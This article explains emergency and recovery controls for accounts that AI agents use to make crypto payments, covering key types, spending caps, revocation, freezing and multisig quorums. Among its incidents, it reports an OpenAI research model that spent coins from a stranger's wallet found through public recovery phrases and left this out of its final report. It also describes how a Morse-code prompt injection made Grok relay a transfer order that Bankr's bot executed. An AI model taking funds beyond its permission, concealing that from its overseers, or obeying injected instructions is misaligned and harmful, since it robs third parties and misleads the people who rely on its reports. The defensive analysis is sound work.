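# Recovery and emergency controls for accounts run by AI agents

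## Agent accounts, their keys and the ways they fail

Recovery and emergency controls stop payments from an account when something has gone wrong, or return the account to its rightful owner. They matter more when an AI agent makes the payments. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling other software to search the web, run code, send messages and, if given the means, spend money. An agent account lets such a program make payments without asking a person each time. The agent pays using a credential called the agent key. Ideally, the person or organisation behind the agent keeps a separate credential, the owner key, which controls the account's rules. In practice, many accounts use a single key for both purposes, which causes much of the trouble.

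Many agent accounts are on blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, because accounts are easier to open there. In conventional finance, Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a software agent cannot become a customer on its own. Somebody first has to complete account opening, identity checks and money-laundering screening. On a blockchain, a program can create a working address in well under a second, but nobody has a record of who owns it, which becomes a problem when the owner needs to recover the account.

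### Accounts, keys and signatures

A blockchain account in its simplest form is an address with a balance recorded in a ledger. Control of the account depends on a pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key is a very large random number, *d*, which the holder keeps secret. Wallet software multiplies a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve by *d* to get the public key, *Q* = *dG*. This takes almost no time, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from *Q* to *d* on an ordinary computer. On Solana, the public key is also the address. Ethereum hashes the public key, producing a fixed-length fingerprint of it, and uses the last 20 bytes as the address.

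To make a payment, the software writes a message that states the recipient, the amount and something unique to that payment, so that nobody can submit it twice. It combines the message with the private key to produce a signature. Any computer on the network can check the signature using the public key, without needing the private key. If the check passes and the balance is large enough, the network records the payment. The check establishes only that someone with the private key signed this exact message, so it can't distinguish between the owner, the agent and a thief. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the private key a bearer asset because, like a banknote, it works for whoever has it.

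In June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent coins from someone else's crypto wallet while working on a task. OpenAI had asked it to update a crypto trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose coins have almost no real value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model had no funded wallet and failed to get free test coins. It then searched for recovery phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet can regenerate its keys, that developers had made public. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, it checked 362 addresses, found one with just enough coins, spent them, and left this out of its final response. The network would have processed real money in the same way.

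### Why a blockchain payment stays paid

The institutions that handle a card payment each keep their own records. If the cardholder disputes the payment, the bank that issued the card can credit them and claim the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim. This can work weeks or months later, because every party has an account with a named institution that has agreed to the card network's rules. Ordinary bank transfers are harder to reverse. The sender's bank generally has to ask the receiving bank for the money, and by then the recipient may have emptied the account.

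A blockchain has no institution that can reverse a payment. Many independent computers apply the same rules, which let money leave a simple account only with a valid signature for its address. The sender of a mistaken payment can get it back only if the recipient signs a new payment returning the money. Undoing the original would mean persuading most of the network to rewrite the ledger, which in practice does not happen for one person's error. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility among the characteristic features of cryptocurrency, along with the ability to open accounts without registration. The main exception is tokens whose issuer can freeze balances.

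Transfers made by a thief are equally final. In May 2024 someone obtained the private keys of the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin and moved out about 4,500 bitcoin, worth over $300 million. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) attributes the theft to the compromised keys and the exchange's poor handling of them, not to a flaw in the blockchain, and describes the transfers as technically valid and irreversible.

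An owner who cannot reverse a payment can still seek compensation, though the prospects are poor there too. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that cap, a firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, however much its agent sent away. The researchers propose that the company running an agent lock up a deposit in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. If a verifier finds in the agent's logs that the agent broke a stated promise, the contract pays the user a sum fixed in advance, so the payout works more like a penalty than a refund. On three sets of test tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any.

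### Four ways to give an agent an account

The quickest way to give an agent an account is to generate a plain private key and put it where the agent's software can read it, often in an ordinary file. The agent and the owner then use the same key. The developer can stop the agent by shutting down its software, but anyone who has a copy of the key can still use the account. Nobody can replace the key, because the account's address is calculated from it. If the key leaks, the only remedy is to move the remaining assets to a new address before somebody else takes them.

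In a smart contract account, a program on the blockchain holds the money, and its rules determine what each signature can authorise. The owner can register an agent key with narrow powers, say $50 a day to a short list of recipients, and later cancel it with one transaction and register a new one. Many such programs also allow the owner key to be changed without changing the account's address or moving its balance. Algithami credits standards such as Ethereum's ERC-4337 with separating the authority to make a payment from possession of one particular key. The arrangement adds some fees and code that may contain bugs, and it offers little protection unless the owner limits what the agent key can do.

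A third party can also hold the key and sign when the agent asks. Some providers keep it in a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), an isolated part of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine cannot read what is inside. Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack* dates Coinbase's enclave-backed agent wallets to February 2026. An enclave makes a key hard to copy, but it still signs whatever the agent requests within its rules, so it protects well against leaks and very little against someone fooling the agent. When Coinbase launched its tool, the crypto critic Molly White made this point in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock prompt telling such an agent that it would get the best return by transferring all assets to Molly.

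Here the provider can stop the agent. The crypto trading service Bankr did this in May 2026, when it halted all transactions on its platform, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). Whether the provider can also replace the key depends on its design, and if the underlying account is a plain one, a new key still means a new address. The owner usually controls the account only through a login. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with its bot. Its developer, known as 0xDeployer, said that whoever runs the X account controls the wallet, as The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reported. Someone who steals the password to the X account can therefore, in effect, control the wallet.

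Finally, a person or firm can open an ordinary bank or card account and lend the agent a card number or payment credential. The bank can decline a payment, or block the card and issue another, without affecting the account or the money in it. It can do so even for a customer who has lost every password, because it checked the customer's identity at the start. The same check keeps software agents from opening accounts themselves. The owner depends on the bank, however, which can also block legitimate payments. Disputes may also be difficult when the agent is at fault, because the owner gave it the card on purpose and card rules mainly address theft and faulty or undelivered goods. A purchase made because the agent misread a request may not be grounds for a dispute.

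### Five failures

Agent accounts commonly fail in five ways. These failures need different responses, mostly because they differ in who holds the keys afterward. The table applies to an account with separate agent and owner keys.

| Failure | Who can use the agent key | Who can use the owner key | Does switching off the agent stop the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent errs | The agent | The owner | Yes, if anything is left |
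| Someone manipulates the agent | The agent, on the attacker's instructions | The owner | Yes, if anything is left |
| The agent key leaks | The agent and the thief | The owner | No |
| Someone steals the owner key | The agent, plus anyone the thief adds | The owner and the thief | No |
| The owner loses the owner key | The agent | Nobody | Yes, but nobody can cancel the agent key |

An account with a single plain key has no separate agent and owner keys, so a leak exposes the whole account to theft and losing the key means losing access permanently.

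### The agent errs: Lobstar Wilde

ForkLog (2026) reported that on 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Pash had built the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and given it an X account and access to trading services. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent five per cent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged from it on X.

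*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a post-mortem Pash published under the name pashpashpash, traces the loss to a crash caused by a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider rejected every request containing the malformed message. OpenClaw normally has the agent write important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation, but condensing needs a successful request, so this never happened. Pash had to start a new session. The agent's personality and list of tools survived in files on disk, but the fact that it already owned about 52 million tokens had appeared only in the crashed conversation. The agent read back through its old exchanges and picked up the tipping habit from them, but not its token balance.

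On 22 February an X user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the full balance, about 52.4 million tokens, for what it had just bought and sent all of it.

On paper the transfer came to about $441,000, the figure in both SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Pash put it at roughly $450,000, and the agent's own post at a quarter of a million. Such a spread is normal for a token a few days old with few buyers. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got around $40,000, some nine per cent of the paper value, because a sale that size pushed the price down. Pash could not have cashed the holding for $441,000 at that moment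 either, so $40,000 is probably the better measure of what left the wallet. (The publicity then drove up trading, and with the fees the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the weekend.)

An X user called Branch suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a raw figure from an API and sent a thousand times that amount. The sizes fit reasonably well, since a thousandth of the holding was worth between $250 and $450, or around 4 SOL. But the memory explanation has better support, because Pash could read the agent's records and describes that fault in some detail, while Branch was guessing from outside.

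Under either explanation, no attacker broke in and no key leaked. The safeguards Pash discusses all concern the agent's memory, and the post-mortem mentions no wallet limit on payment size. All the tokens went in one transaction, so switching the agent off afterwards would have saved none of them. Only a rule that applies before the payment can prevent a loss like this.

### Someone manipulates the agent

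The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads as part of its work, and the agent follows them. In May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok, xAI's chatbot, decoded it and posted the result as a reply. The decoded text was a transfer order addressed to Bankr's bot, which treated it as a command and moved 3 billion DRB tokens out of the wallet linked to Grok's account. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $155,000 to $180,000. The Insider reports about $200,000 and says that, according to 0xDeployer, 80% had been returned.

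The Insider reports that the attacker had noticed beforehand that Grok's wallet held a membership token that widened its transfer rights on the platform. The limits on an account can therefore depend on what the account holds. The Insider also reports that Bankr once had a rule against acting on Grok's replies, to prevent this kind of attack, but had not carried it over into the latest version of its agent.

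Manipulation looks like error on the ledger, since the agent signs with its own key in both cases. But an attacker will keep trying for as long as there is money left, so a cap per payment does little without a cap per day. Manipulation can also be hard to distinguish from a leaked key from outside. The market-commentary agent AIXBT lost 55 ETH, about $100,000, in March 2025. Its maintainer spoke of both unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard and malicious prompting, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The team paused the dashboard and moved to new keys, which was a sensible response to either.

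### The agent key leaks: Owockibot

Owockibot was an experiment by people behind Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. It ran a board where agents could claim small paid tasks. Kryll's *Owockibot Audit Report* counts over 100 of these bounties, averaging about $56 each. In early February 2026, the agent published the private keys to its hot wallet (a wallet whose keys are kept on an internet-connected machine) in several public places, including a GitHub repository. The leak led to a loss of about $2,100, and the project's token fell sharply. Kevin Owocki, who ran the project, halted the bot's crypto operations and began redesigning the system around security.

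Perhaps the most useful lesson of the case is that taking the money required no skill and only the wallet's small balance limited the loss. Halting the bot could not cancel the key, so anyone who had copied it could keep signing transactions from that address indefinitely and take any money that arrived later.

Deleting a published key does not help much either. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and identifies 520 that leaked credentials. Of these, 466 did so during normal use, most often because the program printed the credential into its output, where the agent and its logs pick it up. After the researchers reported the problem, maintainers removed credentials written into the code of 107 repositories, but the same credentials survived in over 50 independent copies.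 A leaked key needs to be cancelled, which is impossible with a plain private key.

### Someone steals the owner key, or the owner loses it

The owner key can change the account's rules, so a thief who has it can raise the spending limit, register a new agent key or lock the owner out. On 8 June 2026 attackers took more than $31 million from Humanity Protocol, a blockchain project. Malware on one developer's machine had given them seven private keys, which the team had accidentally backed up there about a year earlier. Six were owner keys for Safe accounts, a widely used type of smart contract account. The attackers had authorised everything with legitimate keys, and the project's report, in CoinMarketCap's *Humanity Protocol* (2026), found no bug in any contract.

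Thieves can empty a wallet without access to the owner's device. In summer 2026 they stole from wallets whose owners had generated their recovery phrases on a Coldcard, a device that keeps bitcoin keys offline. The device had used a predictable process instead of proper randomness, so attackers could reproduce the process on their own computers and guess the phrases (Fortune, 2026). Ido Ben-Natan, who heads the security firm Blockaid, said in The Block's *Coldcard bitcoin exploit exposes crypto's 'original sin' of private keys* (2026) that a private key is a single point of failure for the same reason that it keeps everyone else out.

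Losing a key can also put an account's money out of reach. Prime Trust, a company that provided financial services to crypto startups, could not get into a wallet holding $38.9 million and had not written down the recovery phrases. 404 Media reported that the lockout was the main reason for the company's bankruptcy. Software can also lose keys without any human carelessness. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes an agent framework with a bug that gave the agent one key and saved a different one. After a restart, the agent had a new address, and any money sent to the old one could never be recovered.

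Losing the owner key is worse in one respect when an agent uses the account. A smart contract account still accepts the agent key, so the agent keeps paying within its limits, and nobody can change those limits or cancel the key. The owner may not notice the loss for months, because they need the owner key only to change something.

### Halting and recovery

Halting an account stops any more money from leaving it, while recovery returns control of it to the rightful owner. People often mean both when they talk about getting an account back, but a control can do one without the other.

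Cancelling the agent key halts the agent, but a thief who has the owner key can still use it. Recovery means installing a new owner key. If that change takes effect only after a waiting period, the thief can keep spending in the meantime unless something else blocks payments. Owocki halted the agent but could not block payments from the address. Prime Trust's wallet can't make any payments, and its owner has no way to regain access. Lobstar Wilde's case called for neither a halt nor a recovery, since Pash never lost control of the account. Getting back tokens that have already left is a separate problem, and it can become hard within minutes.

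Someone who can only halt an account might make the owner miss a payment or a trade but cannot take the money, while someone who can replace the owner key can take all of it. An owner can therefore reasonably give the power to halt to several people, or even to an automatic monitor, but replacing the key should require a delay and more than one person's agreement. The power to halt still needs some limit, such as an expiry date on every freeze, because someone who could freeze an account indefinitely could demand money to unfreeze it.

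## Spending limits, revocation and freezing by hand

An owner can most easily contain a stolen agent key by limiting its power in advance. Wallet providers usually let the owner set a spending cap, the period it covers, a list of permitted recipients and an expiry date. An important difference between providers is where they check these settings. Circle, the company behind the dollar-backed token USDC, checks them on its own servers. Spend Permissions, which the crypto exchange Coinbase built for its blockchain Base and several others, checks them in a smart contract.

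### Limits on a Circle wallet

Circle asks the owner for four spending caps (per transaction, per day, per week and per month), each at least as large as the one before. An owner who sets none gets a default of 100 USDC a month. According to Circle's *command reference*, the caps use rolling windows, so a daily cap covers the last 24 hours rather than resetting at midnight. Any change requires a code that Circle emails to the owner.

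The caps apply only to USDC and its euro counterpart, EURC, so they don't limit how much ether or other tokens the wallet can send. Caps of this kind would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde, which gave away its own memecoin.

Owners can also use address lists to limit what a wallet does. A recipient list names the only addresses the wallet may pay, and a contract list names the only programs it may call. Either can instead be a list of forbidden addresses. Before an agent can trade on an exchange, it usually has to send the USDC contract an approval, which lets another address, the spender, withdraw up to a stated amount from the wallet later. Circle's contract rule checks that the agent is calling the USDC contract, but not which spender the approval names. An owner who puts USDC on the contract list therefore also needs a recipient list, which does cover spenders. Each list applies to a single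 blockchain, and Circle creates wallets on every blockchain it supports when the owner first logs in, so the owner has to repeat the lists on each one the agent uses.

The caps and lists stay in force until the owner changes them. The agent's access expires when Circle ends its login session after 28 days, and starting a new session requires another emailed code. Circle warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, since anyone who can read the inbox can log in and change the limits.

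### Limits in a contract

With Spend Permissions, the owner signs one message, and the agent can then draw money without asking again. Base's *Use Spend Permissions* lists what the message contains: the owner's account, the spender (here, the agent's own account), the token, the allowance, the length of the period in seconds, and start and end times. To draw money, the agent calls the contract with an amount. The contract should let the money through only if:

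- the owner has approved the permission and nobody has revoked it;
- the current time falls between the start and the end;
- the amount, added to what the agent has already drawn in this period, does not exceed the allowance.

In Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, one example allows 10 USDC every seven days. When a period ends, the count goes back to zero.

The permission has no list of approved recipients. Base's *Spend Permissions* describes a contract that can send the owner's money only to the spender, but the agent can pay anyone from there. The agent key fully controls money that has been drawn but not yet spent, so drawing the full allowance every morning before it is needed increases the possible loss if the key leaks. Owners can also grant the same agent more than one permission, even with identical terms, because the message includes a field, the salt, used only to distinguish them.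 Each permission has its own allowance, so three permissions of $500 a day let the agent draw $1,500 a day.

An expiry date is worth setting even when the owner expects to renew the permission. A spending cap limits what the agent can draw in each period but never ends the permission, and revoking or freezing it requires someone to notice a problem and act. An expiry date ends the permission even if the owner has forgotten about the agent or lost the owner key. The AWS guide *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* describes how two wallet providers, Coinbase and Privy, let an agent sign for a user's wallet. With Coinbase's method, the user picks an expiry of 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, with 30 as the default, while with Privy's the permission lasts until the user revokes it.

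### If the provider's server fails

A server can fail by going down or by wrongly letting payments through. Circle splits each agent wallet's key into two shares and needs both to sign, so it can't move the money alone, and the owner normally can't sign without Circle. An outage at Circle would therefore probably stop all transfers, which would keep the agent from losing money but also keep the owner from moving it.

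A bug or break-in that switched off the checks would be worse, because only Circle enforces the cap. The blockchain would accept a $50,000 payment from a wallet with a $500 limit as long as it was signed with both shares. An attacker would still need a working session, which a hijacked agent already has.

The Spend Permissions contract enforces its limit even when Coinbase is down, but the owner may be unable to revoke a permission during an outage. In Coinbase's sample code, Coinbase's service creates the account that owns the smart contract account, while the spender can be any account, including one unconnected to Coinbase. With that setup, the agent might keep drawing its allowance until the service returned. An owner key held on a separate device avoids this. Coinbase also sells server-side rules called Policies, which cover any type of transaction, and Solana as well as Ethereum-style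 blockchains, but only for accounts inside the customer's own Coinbase project.

Server-side rules can stop an agent faster than a contract change can. Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026), from a company that sells both kinds of control, advises against relying on a contract change as the emergency stop, because the agent can keep acting until the network has recorded the change, whereas a server can refuse the next request. I expect this difference to matter less when there is a spending cap, because the cap still applies during the wait. The wait is also short compared with the hours an owner may take to notice a theft, since new blocks arrive every few seconds on Base and about every 12 seconds on Ethereum. Without a cap, the owner could lose everything in a few seconds. Alchemy recommends using both, with a server check in front of the contract's rule, which seems right.

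### The most a thief can take

Suppose the agent key leaks and the owner revokes it after a time *T*. The cap is *L* per period *W*. If the limit is rolling, no stretch of time as long as *W* can contain more than *L* in payments. Cut *T* into consecutive stretches of length *W*, the last of which may be shorter. The number of stretches is *T*/*W* rounded up, and each holds at most *L*, so

loss ≤ *L* × ⌈*T*/*W*⌉

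where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With a cap of $500 a day and a leak that goes unnoticed for 30 hours, *T*/*W* is 1.25, which rounds up to 2, and the loss is at most $1,000. A thief can actually reach that figure by taking $500 at once and another $500 a day later.

If the limit resets at fixed times, the same 30 hours can touch one more period, because they can start late in one and end early in another:

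loss ≤ *L* × (⌈*T*/*W*⌉ + 1)

If an account has a $500 daily limit that resets at midnight, and its key leaks at 11 p.m. on Monday, a thief can take up to $1,500 before the owner revokes the key 30 hours later, at 5 a.m. on Wednesday, because that period covers parts of three days. If the key leaks at noon on Monday instead, the same 30 hours cover parts of only two days, and the thief can take up to $1,000.

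| Time until revocation | Rolling $500 a day | $500 a day, fixed resets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $500 | $1,000 |
| 30 hours | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 7 days | $3,500 | $4,000 |
| 28 days | $14,000 | $14,500 |

Fixed resets matter most for quick thefts. If a $500 daily limit resets at midnight, a thief who can choose when to start can take $500 just before midnight and $500 just after. Circle's limits are rolling. Base's contract stores a start, an end and a running total for each period, so the fixed-reset formula applies to it, even though Coinbase's documentation lists "rolling windows" as an option.

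The table also shows that once the owner can react within a day, reacting faster doesn't lower the maximum loss under a rolling daily cap, because the thief can take the whole $500 in the first second. Only a smaller cap lowers it. When the owner reacts slowly, weekly and monthly caps limit the loss more than the daily cap does, because each cap sets its own maximum and the smallest applies. An owner who adds caps of $1,500 a week and $3,000 a month to the $500 daily cap loses at most $3,000 over 28 days, compared with $14,000 under the daily cap alone.

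The formula covers only payments that count toward the cap. Money already in the agent's own account adds to the worst case. With a Base permission of $500 a day and $200 drawn but unspent, the worst case for the 30 hours is $1,700. Tokens outside the cap and old approvals also add to it. Circle counts an approval's full amount when the agent submits it, so a withdrawal under that approval doesn't count again, even if it happens much later.

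A tight cap limits how much a thief can take, but it also blocks legitimate payments above the cap. A thief can still use up the allowance each day so that the agent can't pay its bills.

### Revoking an agent key

On Coinbase, the owner revokes an agent's permission by listing the account's permissions, finding the agent's and sending a revocation that identifies it by its hash. The revocation is a blockchain transaction, so somebody has to pay a fee. The owner should wait for it to complete, then list the permissions again to check that the agent's appears as revoked. Revocation is permanent, though the owner can sign a new permission later. The contract also accepts a revocation from the spender, so an owner who has lost the owner key but still controls the agent's account can use the agent key to end the permission.

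Revoking the permission isn't enough if the agent's software also held the owner's Coinbase credentials, because anyone who has those credentials could grant a new one. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC (2026)* recommends replacing both the API key and the wallet secret, the separate credential that Coinbase requires for signing.

Circle's command-line tool has no single command that revokes an agent. The logout command deletes the credentials stored on that machine but leaves the session itself valid. Resetting the limits is no substitute either, since it removes the owner's custom rules and brings back the default of 100 USDC a month. The best available sequence seems to be this:

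1. Working from a machine the agent can't use, add a recipient list that contains only the owner's own address, on each blockchain where the wallet has money. Whoever has the session can then send USDC only to the owner.
2. Cancel any pending transactions.
3. Make sure that neither the agent nor a thief can read the email inbox, or they can log in again and undo the first step.
4. Log out on every machine that ran the tool.
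5. Move the remaining money to the owner's address. The caps apply to the owner as well, so a large balance means either raising them or moving it in instalments.

Stablecoin Insider advises tightening the existing cap first and never running a reset during an incident. But Circle's tool no longer overwrites an existing rule, so the owner has to reset the cap before tightening it. Adding a rule where none exists doesn't require a reset. Stablecoin Insider also gives the session length as seven days, while Circle's current figure is 28, so an owner relying on the older figure might remove the recipient list three weeks too early.

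Even a well-executed revocation leaves several things open.

| What stays open | Why | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in flight | The agent signed them before the revocation | Cancelling them before the network records them |
| Sessions on other machines | Logging out clears one machine | Logging out everywhere and keeping tight limits until the sessions expire |
| Approvals to other contracts | The token's contract stores them, and withdrawals bypass the provider | Setting each approval to zero, in its own transaction |
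| Exported private keys | A copied key can sign without the provider | Replacing the key, or moving everything to a new address |

On Ethereum-style blockchains, the usual way to cancel a pending payment is to send a replacement transaction with the same sequence number and a higher fee, which works only if the network records the replacement first. Cobo, a crypto custody company, includes commands for this in its agent wallet. Payments are harder to stop in x402, a protocol in which an agent attaches a signed payment to a web request and another party later submits it to the blockchain. Stablecoin Insider points out that this party can still submit the payment after the owner has ended the session.

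Exported keys deserve the most suspicion. Circle's tool lets a user import a private key and run it as a local wallet. Circle's limits don't apply to that wallet, even if another wallet on the same machine has carefully set caps.

### Freezing instead of revoking

In Cobo's system, the agent proposes a "pact" that sets out the job, a plan, spending limits and the conditions under which the permission ends. Once the owner approves it, the agent gets an API key that works only within those terms. One of Cobo's examples sets thresholds of $600 and five transactions in any 24 hours, and the pact ends automatically after 90 days or 12 transactions.

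Cobo describes a freeze as blocking the agent's access while leaving the pact unchanged, so the agent can resume without a new approval once the owner lifts the freeze. Revocation permanently ends the pact and invalidates its API key. The agent can then propose a new pact, which the owner has to approve. Both controls take effect on the agent's next request. Card issuers offer customers a similar choice between locking a card in an app and reporting it stolen, which gets them a new number.

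Freezing is the better first step when the owner only suspects a problem, because a false alarm then means just a few missed payments. It is not enough if the key has leaked, because lifting the freeze would let both the thief and the agent use the key again. A sensible order is to freeze, check the recent payments, and then either lift the freeze or revoke. Base's contract has no freeze, so an owner there has to revoke on suspicion and sign a new permission if the alarm was false.

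Cobo's controls depend on the owner first pairing the wallet with Cobo's app, a step the owner could easily skip. According to Cobo, the agent is the owner until then and its pacts take effect automatically, so the agent sets its own limits.

### Bankr halts everyone

On 19 May 2026, the crypto trading service Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its customers' wallets. This was separate from the Morse code theft from Grok's wallet on 4 May. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the thief in that theft never touched a private key.

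Bankr stopped all swaps, transfers and token launches on its platform and promised to reimburse every loss. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company halted transactions as a precaution when the first complaints came in, and identified the 14 wallets afterwards. The total loss remained unconfirmed, but Bitcoinist reports that some users said they had lost as much as $150,000 from one wallet, and that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, had traced three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000.

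A provider-wide halt is useful because it needs no diagnosis. Bankr didn't know which wallets the attacker could reach, and more customers might have lost their balances while it found out. The halt also protected people who were asleep or hadn't heard the news. But it stopped every other customer from using their wallet too, including anyone who needed to sell a falling token or add collateral to a loan.

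The halt's effectiveness depends on how the attacker got in, which was disputed. Yu Xian thought the attacker had manipulated the AI agent by exploiting the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. If so, every theft had to pass through Bankr, and the halt would have stopped any further thefts. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether in the attack, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. Someone with the keys could still sign transactions elsewhere, while customers who relied on Bankr were locked out.

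Bankr took the second possibility seriously in its advice to the victims, telling them to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and move any remaining tokens immediately. But while transfers on the platform were halted, presumably only customers who could sign transactions outside Bankr could move their tokens. If the halt had still allowed withdrawals to addresses registered beforehand, customers who had registered one could have moved theirs too.

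The promise to reimburse victims also affects the operator's incentives. An operator that reimburses thefts but not missed trades has good reason to halt early and resume late. Customers may well accept that from a service holding small balances, but it is a poor fit for an agent whose payments can't wait.

Spending caps on each wallet would make the decision about which ones to freeze less urgent. With a rolling limit of $500 a day on each that the attacker could not get around, 14 wallets could lose at most $7,000 in the first day, and the operator could take an hour to work out which ones to freeze. If the attacker had the private keys, only a limit inside a smart contract account would hold, and only if the stolen keys could not change it.

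## Multisig approval and split keys

Spending caps and revocation work only while the owner key is under its owner's control. A multisig makes theft or loss of a key less dangerous by dividing the owner's authority among several keys. The account executes a transaction only when a set number of them, the quorum, have signed it. A 2-of-3 account needs signatures from any two of its three keys.

### A payment from a Safe account

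Suppose a company keeps $200,000 in a Safe account with three owner keys, held by Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a quorum of two. The company needs to pay a $20,000 invoice.

1. Ana proposes the payment in Safe's app. The proposal states the recipient, the amount, any instructions for another contract and the account's next sequence number. The app hashes these details together with the account's address and the blockchain's identifier, so a signature on the hash is good only for this transaction from this account.
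2. Ana signs the hash with her key. Ben opens the proposal on his own device and signs too. Safe's server stores the proposal and the signatures, and nothing has reached the blockchain yet, so signing is free and the two can do it days apart.
3. Somebody submits the transaction and both signatures to the account's contract and pays the fee. This person doesn't have to be an owner.
4. The contract recomputes the hash using its own current sequence number and works out which address made each signature. It goes ahead only if at least two owners have signed. The signatures have to arrive sorted by address, which prevents Ana from signing twice and counting as two people.
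5. The contract sends the money and raises its sequence number by one, so nobody can use the same signatures again.

The contract applies the same check when the owners add an owner, lower the quorum or install a module. Any two people who can together pay an invoice can therefore also take over the account.

A Safe signature has no expiry date. If Ben signs a payment that never goes out, his signature still works months later, as long as he is still an owner and no other transaction has used the payment's sequence number. Ben can't withdraw it alone. The usual remedy is to execute an empty transaction with the same number, which also needs two signatures.

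### The odds of theft and lockout

A quorum trades two risks against each other. Thieves can empty a *k*-of-*n* account if they steal at least *k* keys, and the owners lose access if more than *n* − *k* keys are lost. Suppose a thief gets each key with probability *p* over some period, and that the keys' fates are independent of one another. Then

P(theft) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

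where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of *n*. If the owners lose each key with probability *q*, then

P(lockout) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

For a 2-of-3 account with *p* = 5%, the theft formula gives 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.73%. The 5% is an illustration, and the table uses it for both theft and loss.

| Quorum | Theft | Lockout |
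|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.26% | 0.003% |

In 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 accounts, the risks of theft and lockout are equal because a thief needs a bare majority of the keys, and losing a bare majority locks the owners out. Adding owners without raising the quorum makes theft easier. A company that goes from 2-of-3 to 2-of-5 to give two more executives keys roughly triples its risk of theft, but will almost never be locked out. A 2-of-2 account is hard to rob but has nearly twice the lockout risk of a single key, so it makes sense only if the owners have another way to replace a lost key.

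### Keys that fail together

The formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the theft of one key doesn't make the theft of the next more likely. In practice it often does. Humanity Protocol lost six Safe owner keys to a single malware infection. Keys from the same vendor can also share a flaw. If three owners had each generated a recovery phrase on an affected Coldcard, attackers could have guessed all three keys by the same method. Anyone who controls the website where all the owners read their proposals can mislead them all at once, as happened in the Bybit theft of 2025.

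Signers' habits matter too, though they are harder to see. If Ben always signs within a minute of Ana because he trusts her to have checked, only Ana is reviewing requests, even though the account requires two signatures.

A small chance of a shared failure can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A 1% chance of an event that gives a thief every key at once raises the theft risk from 0.73% to 1.72% for 2-of-3, and from 0.12% to 1.11% for 3-of-5. The risk for 3-of-5 was about a sixth of the risk for 2-of-3 before the shared event was included, but is only about a third lower afterward. An owner with a 2-of-3 account probably gains more by moving one key to a different maker's device in a different building than by adding two more keys. For an agent account, the first precaution is to keep every owner key off any machine where the agent runs, because an agent that can read files can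 read keys stored in them.

### Where to put the agent

An agent can work with a Safe account in three ways.

An agent can propose transactions without having a vote. An owner authorises the agent's address to add proposals to the queue, and the owners sign or ignore them. A thief with the agent's key can fill the queue with junk but can't move anything. This would have helped in the first two failures described earlier, since somebody would have had to sign Lobstar Wilde's transfer of 52 million tokens to a stranger. The drawback is that every payment has to wait for people. If an agent makes fifty small payments a day, its owners will soon approve them without reading, which brings back the problem of habit.

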